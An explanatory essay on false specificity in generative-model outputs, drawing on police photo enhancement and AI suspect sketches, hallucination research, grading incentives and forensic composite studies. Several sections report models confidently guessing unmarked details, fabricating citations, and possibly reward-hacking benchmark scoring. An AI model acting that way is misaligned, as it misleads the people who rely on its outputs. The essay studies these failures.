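# How Generative Models Turn Vague Inputs into Falsely Specific Outputs in Policing, Medicine and Law

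## What it means for an output to say more than its input

Generative models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text or images and produce new text or images of the same kind. Police officers use them to picture suspects and clear up blurred photographs, doctors use them to draft clinical notes, and lawyers use them to draft filings. The input may be a description, a recording, a few facts or a poor photograph, and it often leaves out many details. The model usually produces a finished image or document anyway. Some of the detail in the output comes from the input and some from patterns the model learned in training, and a reader generally cannot tell which is which.

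On 16 September 2026, Auckland police posted a photo on Facebook of an officer and three music-store workers holding a bass guitar, which police had recovered more than three years after it was stolen. They described it as a Fender worth $4,299, but the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one commenter valued it at $600. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that relays reporting by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, the store's manager learned that the bass had looked "too blurry" in the original photo, so someone had used AI to improve it. The real bass was a Fender and had never had a Squier logo. Police called the photo "genuine", confirmed that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", and deleted the post. The Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic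 posted to their Facebook* also reported the admission.

The mistake came to light because the manager knew what had gone missing and a serial number had led police to it. Readers caught a similar mistake after the editor of the Alpine Avalanche, a local newspaper in Texas, ran a blurred picture of a council meeting through AI. The Big Bend Sentinel's *Avalanche news photo creates a stir after AI mishap* (2026) reports that the tool put glasses on one of the people in the picture. The editor missed them, but readers on Facebook objected that the faces were wrong. Investigators can seldom check an image against the truth in this way, because they need the image to learn what a suspect looks like. Pennington's *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (2026) cites official documents showing that New Zealand officers broke their own safeguards several times while using generative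 AI in investigations in 2024 and 2025.

### Settled and open details

An input is *underdetermined* when it does not settle which of several compatible outputs is right. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give as examples the question "Who won the race?" from a user who has not named the race, and a partly masked photograph, which many complete photographs would fit. Most inputs are underdetermined in some respects and clear in others. The blurred Auckland photograph presumably showed that the people in it were holding a bass guitar. It left the maker's name open, because some sharp pictures compatible with the blur would have a Fender logo and others a Squier one.

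*False specificity* occurs when an output states or shows a detail that differs among the outputs compatible with the input, without marking it as a guess. "False" describes the implied claim to knowledge, since the detail itself may turn out to be true. If the software had drawn a Fender logo, the picture would have matched the guitar and probably nobody would have complained. But the logo would still have come from what the model had learned from its training data, and the picture would have been no better as evidence of who made the guitar.

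Vashurin and colleagues put a number on how much an input leaves open. Let x be the input, Z the fully specified request that the user had in mind, and Y the answer. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H and counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the best possible predictor,

H(Y | x) = average of H(Y | Z) over the requests that x might stand for + specification uncertainty.

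Specification uncertainty is therefore the amount of uncertainty that clarifying the request can be expected to remove. Suppose "Who won the race?" refers to one of two races with equal probability, and a different runner won each. The answer has one bit of uncertainty before the user names the race and none afterwards, so all of it is specification uncertainty. The answer to "How will this fair coin land?" also has one bit of uncertainty, but the question is already clear, so clarification would remove none of it. If the same runner won both races, the first question is still vague, but the answer is the same either way, so specification uncertainty is zero.

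Better training can reduce the error that a real model adds, but not specification uncertainty, which depends only on the input and the world. A stronger image model may produce better guesses at logos, but the blurred image contains the same information as before.

The other half of the definition concerns whether the output marks its guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five downloadable language models, once in full and once with the subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the stripped questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, against 39.1% for the full versions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to stripped questions (5.7%) named an assumption or noted that something was missing.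 The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and had set their reasoning low or off, so the models might mark more of their guesses if allowed longer answers or more reasoning.

Marking also has to identify which detail is doubtful. Under New Zealand police policy, as News Wire describes it, staff should label AI output and name the tool. Viewers would have learned from such a label that AI had been used on the photograph, but not that the logo was the part to doubt.

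A model can also get a clear input wrong, which is a different fault. PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025) reports that police in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add their insignia to a photograph of a drug bust and did not notice that it had altered the whole image and garbled the text. Anyone can find that sort of error by comparing the altered picture with the original. The same comparison can't expose a filled-in detail, such as a Squier logo added to a blur, because the blur shows too little to contradict it.

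False specificity also differs from lying. A liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive, whereas the Auckland staff member seems only to have wanted a clearer picture. Inventing details is also acceptable in fiction and illustration. An image model prompted for a woman reading in a café has to give her some age, hair colour and clothing. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses prompts that deliberately omit such attributes to study how image models fill them in. The added details are harmless as long as nobody mistakes the image for a record of a real woman.

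*Hallucination* is the usual name for model output that is untrue or that its source does not support, and false specificity is one kind of hallucination. Researchers also use narrower terms. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses "unsupported specificity", and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "overcommitment" in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. The fault can be small. In Huang and Xu's example, the evidence supports only the claim that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva, but the draft adds a year.

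### Ten plausible details

Each small addition of this kind raises the chance that the output contains an error. Suppose a witness's description leaves ten features of a face open, and a model fills in each with a 0.7 probability of being right. If the ten are independent, the probability that all are right is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028. On average seven features are right, but there is about a 97% chance that at least one is wrong, and nothing in the face shows which. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draft answers to 2,280 prompts and found support for 92.3% of the 11,705 claims in those answers. At that rate, again assuming independence, ten claims would all have support about 45% of the time.

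Still, the completed face tends to look more convincing than any one of its features. In a related error, the conjunction fallacy, people judge a specific claim to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. A post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2022) argues that they are trading accuracy for informativeness. In its example, "Yale" sounds like a good guess and "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" sounds like a weird one, even though the longer answer is true whenever the shorter one is. The argument is about statements, so applying it to pictures is an inference, though a natural one.

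Treating the details as independent is a simplification, because a model that has in effect settled on a certain type of person will generate hair, skin and clothing to match. Suppose instead that all ten details depend on one hidden guess, which is right with probability 0.7. Each detail is right with probability 0.9 if the guess is right and 0.233 if it is wrong, so each detail's overall probability of being right is still 0.7.

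| How the ten details relate | Average number right | All ten right | Three or fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 | 3% | 1% |
| One shared guess, as above | 7 | 24% | 24% |
| All right or all wrong together | 7 | 70% | 30% |

Correlation makes both a perfect result and a thoroughly wrong one far more likely. It also lets a reviewer learn about the other nine details by checking one. With the shared guess, confirming one detail raises the chance that each of the others is correct from 70% to about 83%, and finding it wrong lowers that chance to about 39%. If the details were independent, the chance would stay at 70% either way.

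When a model chooses details that fit together, they contain no contradictions to alert anyone if the guess behind them is wrong. Running the model again may not reveal the error either, because the model can make the same guess each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that models' repeated attempts at programming tasks varied more, on average, when the task descriptions were underspecified. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks drawn from one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved alike.

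### Accuracy and precision

*Accuracy* is whether a statement is right, and *precision* is how much it rules out. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, illustrate the difference with a witness who might give an assailant's height as "5 feet 11 inches", "around 6 feet" or "fairly tall". Anyone who is 5 feet 11 is also around 6 feet, so the more precise answer is never more likely to be right. A witness who wants to be both truthful and useful has to balance accuracy against precision.

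People have some skill at giving coarser answers when they remember less. Goldsmith and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fisher, in which participants recalled a filmed robbery immediately and again after 40 days. They made as many statements the second time, and about 90% were correct on both occasions, because their later answers were coarser. But Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence warranted, and that a "don't know" option let them avoid doing so. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) asked respondents for ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth, but only 43% of the ranges did.

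Some of the pressure towards precision comes from the audience. In an experiment in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. Although the researchers told them that the true number was 159, 90% preferred the narrow estimate, which was wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) points out that raters of language-model answers may be explicitly told to prefer the more specific one.

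A photorealistic face is about as precise as a description can get. It has an exact hairline and nose whether or not the witness remembered them. Only measurement can show how accurate the face is.

### What an invented detail can do to the people who see it

The *misinformation effect* occurs when misleading information encountered after an event changes a person's memory of it. A witness who saw a man in a hood and later sees a generated picture of him with a thin moustache may come to remember the moustache. According to *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, leading questions and later feedback may also strengthen people's belief that a memory is correct and make them more likely to report it.

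*Source monitoring* means working out where a remembered detail came from. The witness may remember the moustache vividly and still have to decide whether they saw it on the street or in the picture. A witness who gets this wrong may honestly report the model's guess in testimony as something they saw on the street.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It concerns the reviewer more than the witness. For example, an officer, doctor or lawyer may approve a fluent draft despite knowing that the software makes mistakes. The Alpine editor's oversight would fit this description, but the editor blamed haste, and it is hard for an outsider to tell the two apart.

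### Who receives these outputs

In policing, the public also receives these outputs. PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025) reports that police in Goodyear, Arizona, used ChatGPT to turn a basic sketch, drawn from a witness's account, into a lifelike face, which they then released. People who see such a face decide whether it resembles someone they know and whether to call. Detectives decide whom to investigate, and the witness may later have to pick someone from a lineup. Such images can matter even after an arrest. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that officers in League City, Texas, used AI to clarify a blurred booking photograph and then sent the result to the press.

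In medicine, the first person to receive a note drafted by an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes it up) is usually the clinician who was in the room, who decides whether to sign it. The next clinician to open the record was not at the consultation, and may choose a drug or a test based on a symptom or negative finding that nobody mentioned.

In a Washington criminal trial, the defendant offered an AI-enhanced video as evidence. The court refused it under the *Frye* standard, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a method. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington court rejects novel use of AI enhanced video in trial* lists the objections to the enhancement, including that it added information absent from the original files. The court could weigh that objection because the original files still existed, whereas a face generated from a witness's memory has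 no original file to compare it with.

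## Why generative models fill gaps instead of leaving them

Generative models fill gaps partly because of how they produce an output and partly because of how developers train and test them.

### One output out of many possible ones

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process until the text is complete. An image model typically starts from random noise and turns it into a picture, so different noise leads to a different picture. Both kinds of model learn a distribution, which is a range of possible outputs for an input, some more probable than others. If the input leaves a detail open, that detail may vary across the distribution. But the user sees only one output, and it doesn't show which details would vary from one output to another.

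In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a plausible date and no sign that the answer varied.

The missing spread could have been useful because models are often well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large body of text. For example, answers they give a 30% probability are right about 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage. So a model's probabilities can be a fairly accurate measure of how doubtful an answer is, but the reader never sees them.

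### Unstated details take typical values

When a request leaves out an attribute, the model fills it in with whatever usually accompanied such requests in its training data. Suppose a witness doesn't mention facial hair, and 80% of the men in the training photographs who fit the description are clean-shaven. A model that reproduces those proportions will draw a clean-shaven man 80% of the time, and one that favours the most probable option will do so nearly always, but neither result is evidence about the man the witness saw.

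Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, show how strong such a default can be. They asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Although the request left the comparison open, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

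Some details have no typical value for a model to learn. Spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. A model can learn that a birthday is a day and a month, and still have no basis for choosing the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the training data contain none. Imagine mixing valid statements with random false ones in equal numbers, and using the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then

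rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and pretraining tends to make δ small too. A model that has never met someone's birthday can't sort the true date from the false ones, so it must often generate false ones. In a simplified setting, the share of false birthdays from a pretrained model is at least roughly the share of birthday facts that appear only once in its training data. If that is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

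The theorem concerns facts missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues say that it does not cover ambiguous requests, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines. Applying it to underdetermined inputs is therefore an analogy, though a close one, because a model has no more basis for choosing a logo that the blur has erased than for choosing a birthday missing from its training data. *Innovation* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the theory, also notes that language models hallucinate in ways the theory does not cover.

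### The format asks for a complete answer

A generated face has to show a nose of some definite shape, because a single ordinary photograph can't express doubt the way a phrase like "a Fender or a Squier" can when describing a guitar. Forms create a similar but weaker pressure to fill gaps. A clinical note template has a field for the treatment plan, and leaving it empty looks like an oversight even if the doctor and patient never settled on a plan.

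Models often fill in a field even when the prompt allows them not to. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 language models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe. The prompt said they could answer "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6% of the responses assigned a category anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

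A request can also create a gap for the model to fill. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, medicine and other research to 12 downloadable models. A third of the questions had no correct citation, and another third concerned obscure work. Among models with post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, an estimated 34% of answers to the plain question contained a fabricated citation. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It rose only to about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains just part of the increase.

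For the three models without post-training, the rate fell instead, from 9% to 1%. These models often failed to give the citations that the prompt asked for, so their low rates do not show that they were more careful. When Naboulsi later added a fourth such model, its rate rose from 48% to 72%. The model therefore has to have a tendency to fill the slot as well as a slot to fill, and most of these models acquired that tendency in post-training.

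### Grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI, trace models' tendency to fill gaps to the way developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining to answer, however small the chance of being right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points, while "I don't know" always gets 0.

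A penalty for errors changes this. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the same 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with invented facts could score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores when they choose training data and methods, which can make models more likely to guess.

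*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost none. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but with a one-point penalty for errors it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. GPT-5-mini's caution depended on the apparent scoring rules. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted, it stopped declining and overtook o4-mini on accuracy as well.

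Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

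This shows that current scoring discourages caution. It is harder to show that scoring made models guess. Naboulsi compared versions of the same models at successive stages of training and found that most of the rise in fabricated citations came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After that stage, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times those of the original model. They were about 17 times those of the original after the model had also learned from preferences between answers. Imitation involves no reward for guessing, although developers may pick the examples with benchmark scores in mind. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure work, but it didn't. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are a way of gaming the reward is "possibly, but not proven", because simple obedience to the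 request could produce the same results. Finding out would require changing the reward during training.

Besides scoring models on benchmarks, many developers train them on human judgements of which answer is better. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats this training as a separate source of hallucination and points to evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favours long and confident answers, training will push models towards detailed fabrications. If so, new benchmark rules would remove only some of the pressure to fabricate.

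Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable whatever the grading. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be correct on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, replies that models can abstain when uncertain. Both can be right, since a model that cannot answer every question correctly can still decline some. But it has to detect which ones to decline, and all four leading models did this badly on the 4,326 questions. Even when the instructions offered 75% or 90% of a correct answer's credit for declining (the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error), each model without the safeguard scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

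Scoring answers as right, wrong or blank also leaves out partial answers, which suit many inputs that don't determine a single answer. If a model knew only the season of Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" would have been a good answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that real users rarely say how serious an error would be.

### Why running the model again may not reveal the gap

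A single output doesn't show how much the model's answers vary, so an obvious remedy is to ask for several and compare them. If the model gives three different birthdays for the same person, it is guessing. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that it isn't guessing, because a model with a strong default can repeat the same guess.

Suppose a witness doesn't mention whether a man had facial hair, and the model draws men clean-shaven 95% of the time when the description doesn't say. Five pictures will then all agree about 77% of the time. If the witness had said the man was clean-shaven, all five would presumably agree. So if a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the description specified facial hair, five matching pictures should raise that only to about 56%. If the model instead drew half of these men clean-shaven, all five pictures would agree only about 6% of the time,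 and a match would be much stronger evidence that the description specified facial hair. The user normally doesn't know how often the model draws men clean-shaven when the description doesn't say.

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on real questions. Their published scores imply these approximate error rates among the questions each model answered:

| Model | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, when two answers agreed |
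|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 37% |

Checking answers for agreement helped every model, but by very different amounts. More than a third of the Claude Opus 4.5 answers that passed this check were still wrong.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' outputs are by giving 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each response into numbers representing its meaning and used these to score the similarity between responses, with a maximum score of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer even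 wrote an identical nine-word motto. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore not produce real diversity, which matters to anyone who uses a second chatbot for a second opinion.

In the re-examination that counted the river metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity, because two answers to the same request share a topic and style even if their ideas differ. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether people would give more varied answers.

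For someone checking an output, how concentrated the model's ideas are matters more than how they compare with people's. Rewording the request helps somewhat. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the most effective rewordings cut the most common idea's share of the responses the researchers could classify from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

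### An audit of invented memories

A book of machine-written memories shows what these causes can produce together. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) checked 366 first-person entries about Renze's life, one for each day of the year, that ChatGPT models had drafted in 2025. Each entry was about 540 words long and built around an anecdote. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not Renze's memoirs or other records. For nearly every day, the format therefore required a story, but the input didn't specify what had happened.

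An AI auditor compared each entry's central scene with two memoirs, Renze's published writing and talks, and other records that the drafting models had not produced. It gave each day one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
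| Contradicted | The entry makes a claim that the records show to be false | 19 | 5.2% |

In all, 354 of the 366 days (96.7%) failed verification, but some of their scenes may have happened without leaving a record. The audit treated claims as disproved only on the 19 contradicted days.

Some inventions recurred on different days. Keyword searches found possible mentions of children Renze does not have on up to five days, of a car accident in adulthood that never happened on up to five, and of an invented ocean sailing career on up to four. A reader who saw the children mentioned in several entries might take the repetition as confirmation. The surviving records do not show whether the recurrence reflects a strong default in the models or an early invention that carried over within a long conversation.

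The audit covers only its author, Renze, and AI systems assigned nearly all the verdicts. Renze personally ruled on four items. Two more AI raters each rechecked 60 days and agreed with the original in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases on whether a scene was verified. They agreed less often on the four-way verdict (63.3% and 81.7%), mostly because the line between "weak" and "unverified" is unclear. The overall failure rate is therefore more reliable than the split between "weak" and "unverified", though the AI raters may share the same mistakes.

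Newer models did no better with the same inputs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each rewrote 60 of the days, and none of the 120 scenes passed, as one would expect if the main problem was missing information rather than model quality. Renze then gave GPT-5.4 relevant excerpts from the records and told it to use only supported material and to say when it did not know. Ten of the 60 scenes passed and 50 (83.3%) failed. Some of those failures may be less serious than they sound, since an entry that honestly told no story would presumably have failed too. But 26 of the 50 fell into the "weak" category, in which the person or setting is real but the scene is made up.

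## Making a suspect's face from a witness's description

When no camera recorded an offender's face, police may ask a witness to help make a facial composite, a picture built from memory. A finished face needs more detail than most witnesses can supply, so composites contained filled-in detail long before image models existed. Image models now make these composites look like photographs.

### From interview to public appeal

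The process usually starts with a Cognitive Interview, a set of techniques for helping witnesses remember. The interviewer puts the witness at ease, then asks them to think back to when they saw the person and describe the face freely, without guessing. Some interviewers then ask about particular features. In *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques*, Frowd, Erickson and colleagues describe an extended version, the holistic interview, in which the witness also spends a minute thinking about the person's character and then rates the whole face on seven qualities, such as honesty or masculinity.

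A witness's description usually leaves most of the face unspecified. *Evaluating the utility of facial identification information* (Scott, Tredoux and Nortje, 2023) cites earlier research in which more than 80% of the details witnesses gave were correct. But witnesses mostly report things like sex, age, height, build and clothing. They say less about the eyes, nose and mouth, and those details are typically less than 40% accurate. A picture of a face therefore has to show the features that witnesses describe worst, and it can't show height or most clothing, which they describe more readily.

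There are three main ways to turn the description into a face. In the first, an artist draws a faint sketch, adjusts the spacing of the features with the witness, and then adds detail. With a feature system, such as E-FIT or PRO-fit, an operator assembles a face from a library of photographed eyes, noses and mouths, and the witness swaps and resizes them. With a holistic system, such as EvoFIT or EFIT-V, the witness looks at screens of complete faces and picks those most like the offender. The software blends the chosen faces into new ones, and the witness picks again until one is a good likeness. Further controls change the age, weight or apparent health of the whole face.

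These methods deal with gaps in memory differently. An artist can leave a jawline faint if the witness doesn't remember it clearly. A feature system requires a nose, so if the witness doesn't remember the suspect's, the face still gets one from the library. In a holistic system, a witness who picks a face for its eyes also gets its nose and chin.

Police then show the composite to officers or the public, hoping that someone who knows the offender will recognise it.

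### How often people name the right person

Researchers test composites by imitating this process. One group of participants sees a stranger's face and later builds a composite of it. Other people, who know the face, then try to name the composite. Frowd, Erickson and colleagues combined 23 such studies, with 6,464 attempts at naming. The table gives the average rates from their statistical model. It also gives the range of results in the individual studies when participants built the composite one or two days after seeing the face, following a standard interview.

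| Method | Correct names, model estimate | Correct names after one or two days |
|---|---|---|
| EvoFIT | 56.0% | 17.6% to 45.9% |
| Artist's sketch | 21.7% | 6.9% to 15.8% |
| Feature systems | 14.7% | 0% to 11.3% |

The last column is the better guide to police work, where the delay is usually at least a day or two. The model estimates also reflect easier conditions, such as building the face straight away. EvoFIT's results vary so widely mainly because its developers improved it. People building a stranger's face focus heavily on the hair, whereas people who know a face recognise it mostly by the eyes, nose and mouth. When the software hid the hair and ears until the rest of the face was finished, correct naming after a day was at least 36.7%. The holistic interview also multiplied the odds of a correct name by about 2.5 across all three methods.

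Wrong names matter too, because each one may send detectives to an innocent person. In the same one-to-two-day studies, the published figures imply that 4% to 58% of attempts produced a wrong name. In one EvoFIT test, 22.5% of attempts gave the right name and about 53% gave somebody else's. Among people who failed to give the right name, the share who gave a wrong one did not differ reliably between systems. Frowd and colleagues point out that wrong names can still help police eliminate suspects, but that takes detectives' time.

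Long delays make composites less recognisable. Portch, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of forensic delay*, had 40 students build PRO-fit composites of footballers they didn't know. Correct naming dropped sharply when students built the composite three to four hours after seeing the face, was about the same at two days, and fell almost to nothing after a week. In further experiments, participants who wrote down a description of the face three to four hours after seeing it made more recognisable composites later. Police can therefore get more real information about the offender into a composite by asking the witness for a written description early.

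Results from real cases look better, although they measure something different. Frowd, Skelton and colleagues (2025), who developed EvoFIT, describe three police trials of it in *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals*. In Lancashire, 20% of composites led directly to the identification of a suspect. In Derbyshire, 44% produced a name, but 19.3% led to an arrest. In Humberside, which used a later version, 60% led to an identification, and 29% of those identifications led to a conviction, or about 17% of all composites. An identification here means that police found a suspect, who may not have been the offender.

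### Words against pictures

Scott and colleagues compared composites with the witnesses' descriptions. Sixteen students acted as witnesses. Each spent ten minutes with one of two men posing as tarot-card readers, and later described his face and built a composite from memory using a holistic system called ID. Each student also described the other man and built a composite of him while he sat in view.

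The researchers then made a third kind of evidence by having a computer generate faces from the witnesses' descriptions. ID builds a face by adding up 138 standard patterns, called eigenfaces, in different amounts:

face = average face + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c₁₃₈e₁₃₈

Each e is a pattern and each c is its weight. Witnesses had rated 41 attributes of the man's face on five-point scales, and a regression model predicted the weights from those ratings.

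For the main test, 167 people who knew neither man looked at 24 photographs, which showed one of the men and 23 others who resembled him. They saw a written description, a composite and a generated face, one at a time. For each, they removed the photographs that didn't fit and then ranked all 24. The accuracy score was the right man's rank, from 24 for the best match to 1 for the worst. Random ranking would give an average score of 12.5.

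| Evidence | Mean accuracy score | Wrong faces ranked above the right man | Faces kept as possible matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 16.74 | 7.3 | 9.28 |
| Composite | 12.38 | 11.6 | 7.40 |
| Face generated from description | 11.05 | 13.0 | 7.32 |

People ruled out more faces when they used composites, but they did no better than chance at picking out the right one. The third column, which follows from the scores, shows why this is worrying. With a written description, the right man ranked about eighth on average and people kept about nine faces, whereas with a composite he ranked about thirteenth and they kept about seven. These averages don't show how often people kept him, but with composites his average rank was well below those of the faces they kept.

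Poor memory alone can't explain the gap, because the same witnesses supplied all three kinds of evidence. Scott and colleagues suggest that witnesses can leave features they don't remember out of a written description, but a picture has to show those features too, so it contains more errors. Viewers may also treat a picture as an exact portrait and reject anyone who differs from it.

This result supports only cautious conclusions. The study used only two targets, and the pictures of one were noticeably worse, perhaps because ID could not render his face well. The regression used only 60 faces, very few for 41 ratings and 138 weights. The participants were also strangers to both men, while a police appeal is aimed at people who know the offender. Someone might recognise a neighbour from a rough likeness but not from a description such as "medium nose, short dark hair".

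The faces also did not come from a current image model. Scott and colleagues think such models could improve accuracy by filling in features the witness is unsure of with whatever is statistically most likely. That would probably be more accurate than an arbitrary choice, but the most likely nose is just a common nose, and a viewer who rules someone out because of it is relying on the model's training data. They also suggest blurring the uncertain features, which would avoid this problem but make the face less precise.

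### From a hackathon to Goodyear

In December 2022, two developers, Artur Fortunato and Filipe Reynaud, built a hackathon project called Forensic Sketch AI-rtist to generate lifelike faces from witnesses' descriptions. It sent a description to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 image model and let a sketch artist correct the result. They wanted to shorten the time needed to produce a sketch, which they said was two to three hours. Xiang (2023), in *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*, reported that the developers had not released the project and had no active users, but planned to ask police departments for test data.

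According to Digital Camera World, Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that people remember faces as wholes, so a program that works from separate features may produce a face quite unlike the offender's. The developers replied that the program assumes descriptions are trustworthy and that police officers should be responsible for sharing a fair sketch. Their reply does not address the main difficulty, which is that a trustworthy description can still omit features such as the chin.

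Police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, added an image model to their sketching process without replacing the artist. Mike Bonasera, an officer who had drawn the department's sketches for about five years, began putting old drawings into ChatGPT in early 2025. In active cases, he interviews the witness and draws the face by hand, then uses ChatGPT to turn the drawing into something like a photograph. He edits the image with the witness present until the witness says that this is the man. *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* quotes typical instructions, such as making the man older, his eyes "less blue" or his chin wider.

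The department released two of these images in 2025. The first, in April, showed a man with a thick brown moustache, a hoodie and glasses pushed up on his forehead. Police wanted him for trying to grab a student, who escaped. The second followed a shooting in November and showed a man in a beanie with a surprised expression. PetaPixel reports that the witness had mentioned the expression repeatedly. Both carried a disclaimer that the picture was AI-generated and "does not depict a real person".

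Bonasera mainly argues that most people ignore a pencil drawing. The April image brought in hundreds of messages, far more than a sketch normally would, and Bonasera called the response "overwhelming for our detectives" (Phoenix New Times, 2025). Bonasera also says that the realistic image helps witnesses describe the face more precisely because they can see each change immediately. In *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI*, Bonasera told McFarland (2025) that the April case had already produced a few leads. According to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), the department treats the images as a source of leads, not as grounds for arrest.

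By mid-December 2025, neither image had led to an arrest, but two cases are too few to show much. If the method worked as well as EvoFIT did in Lancashire, where one composite in five identified a suspect, two failures in a row would happen 64% of the time. Success depends on how many messages name the offender and how many innocent people detectives have to check first, not on how many messages arrive.

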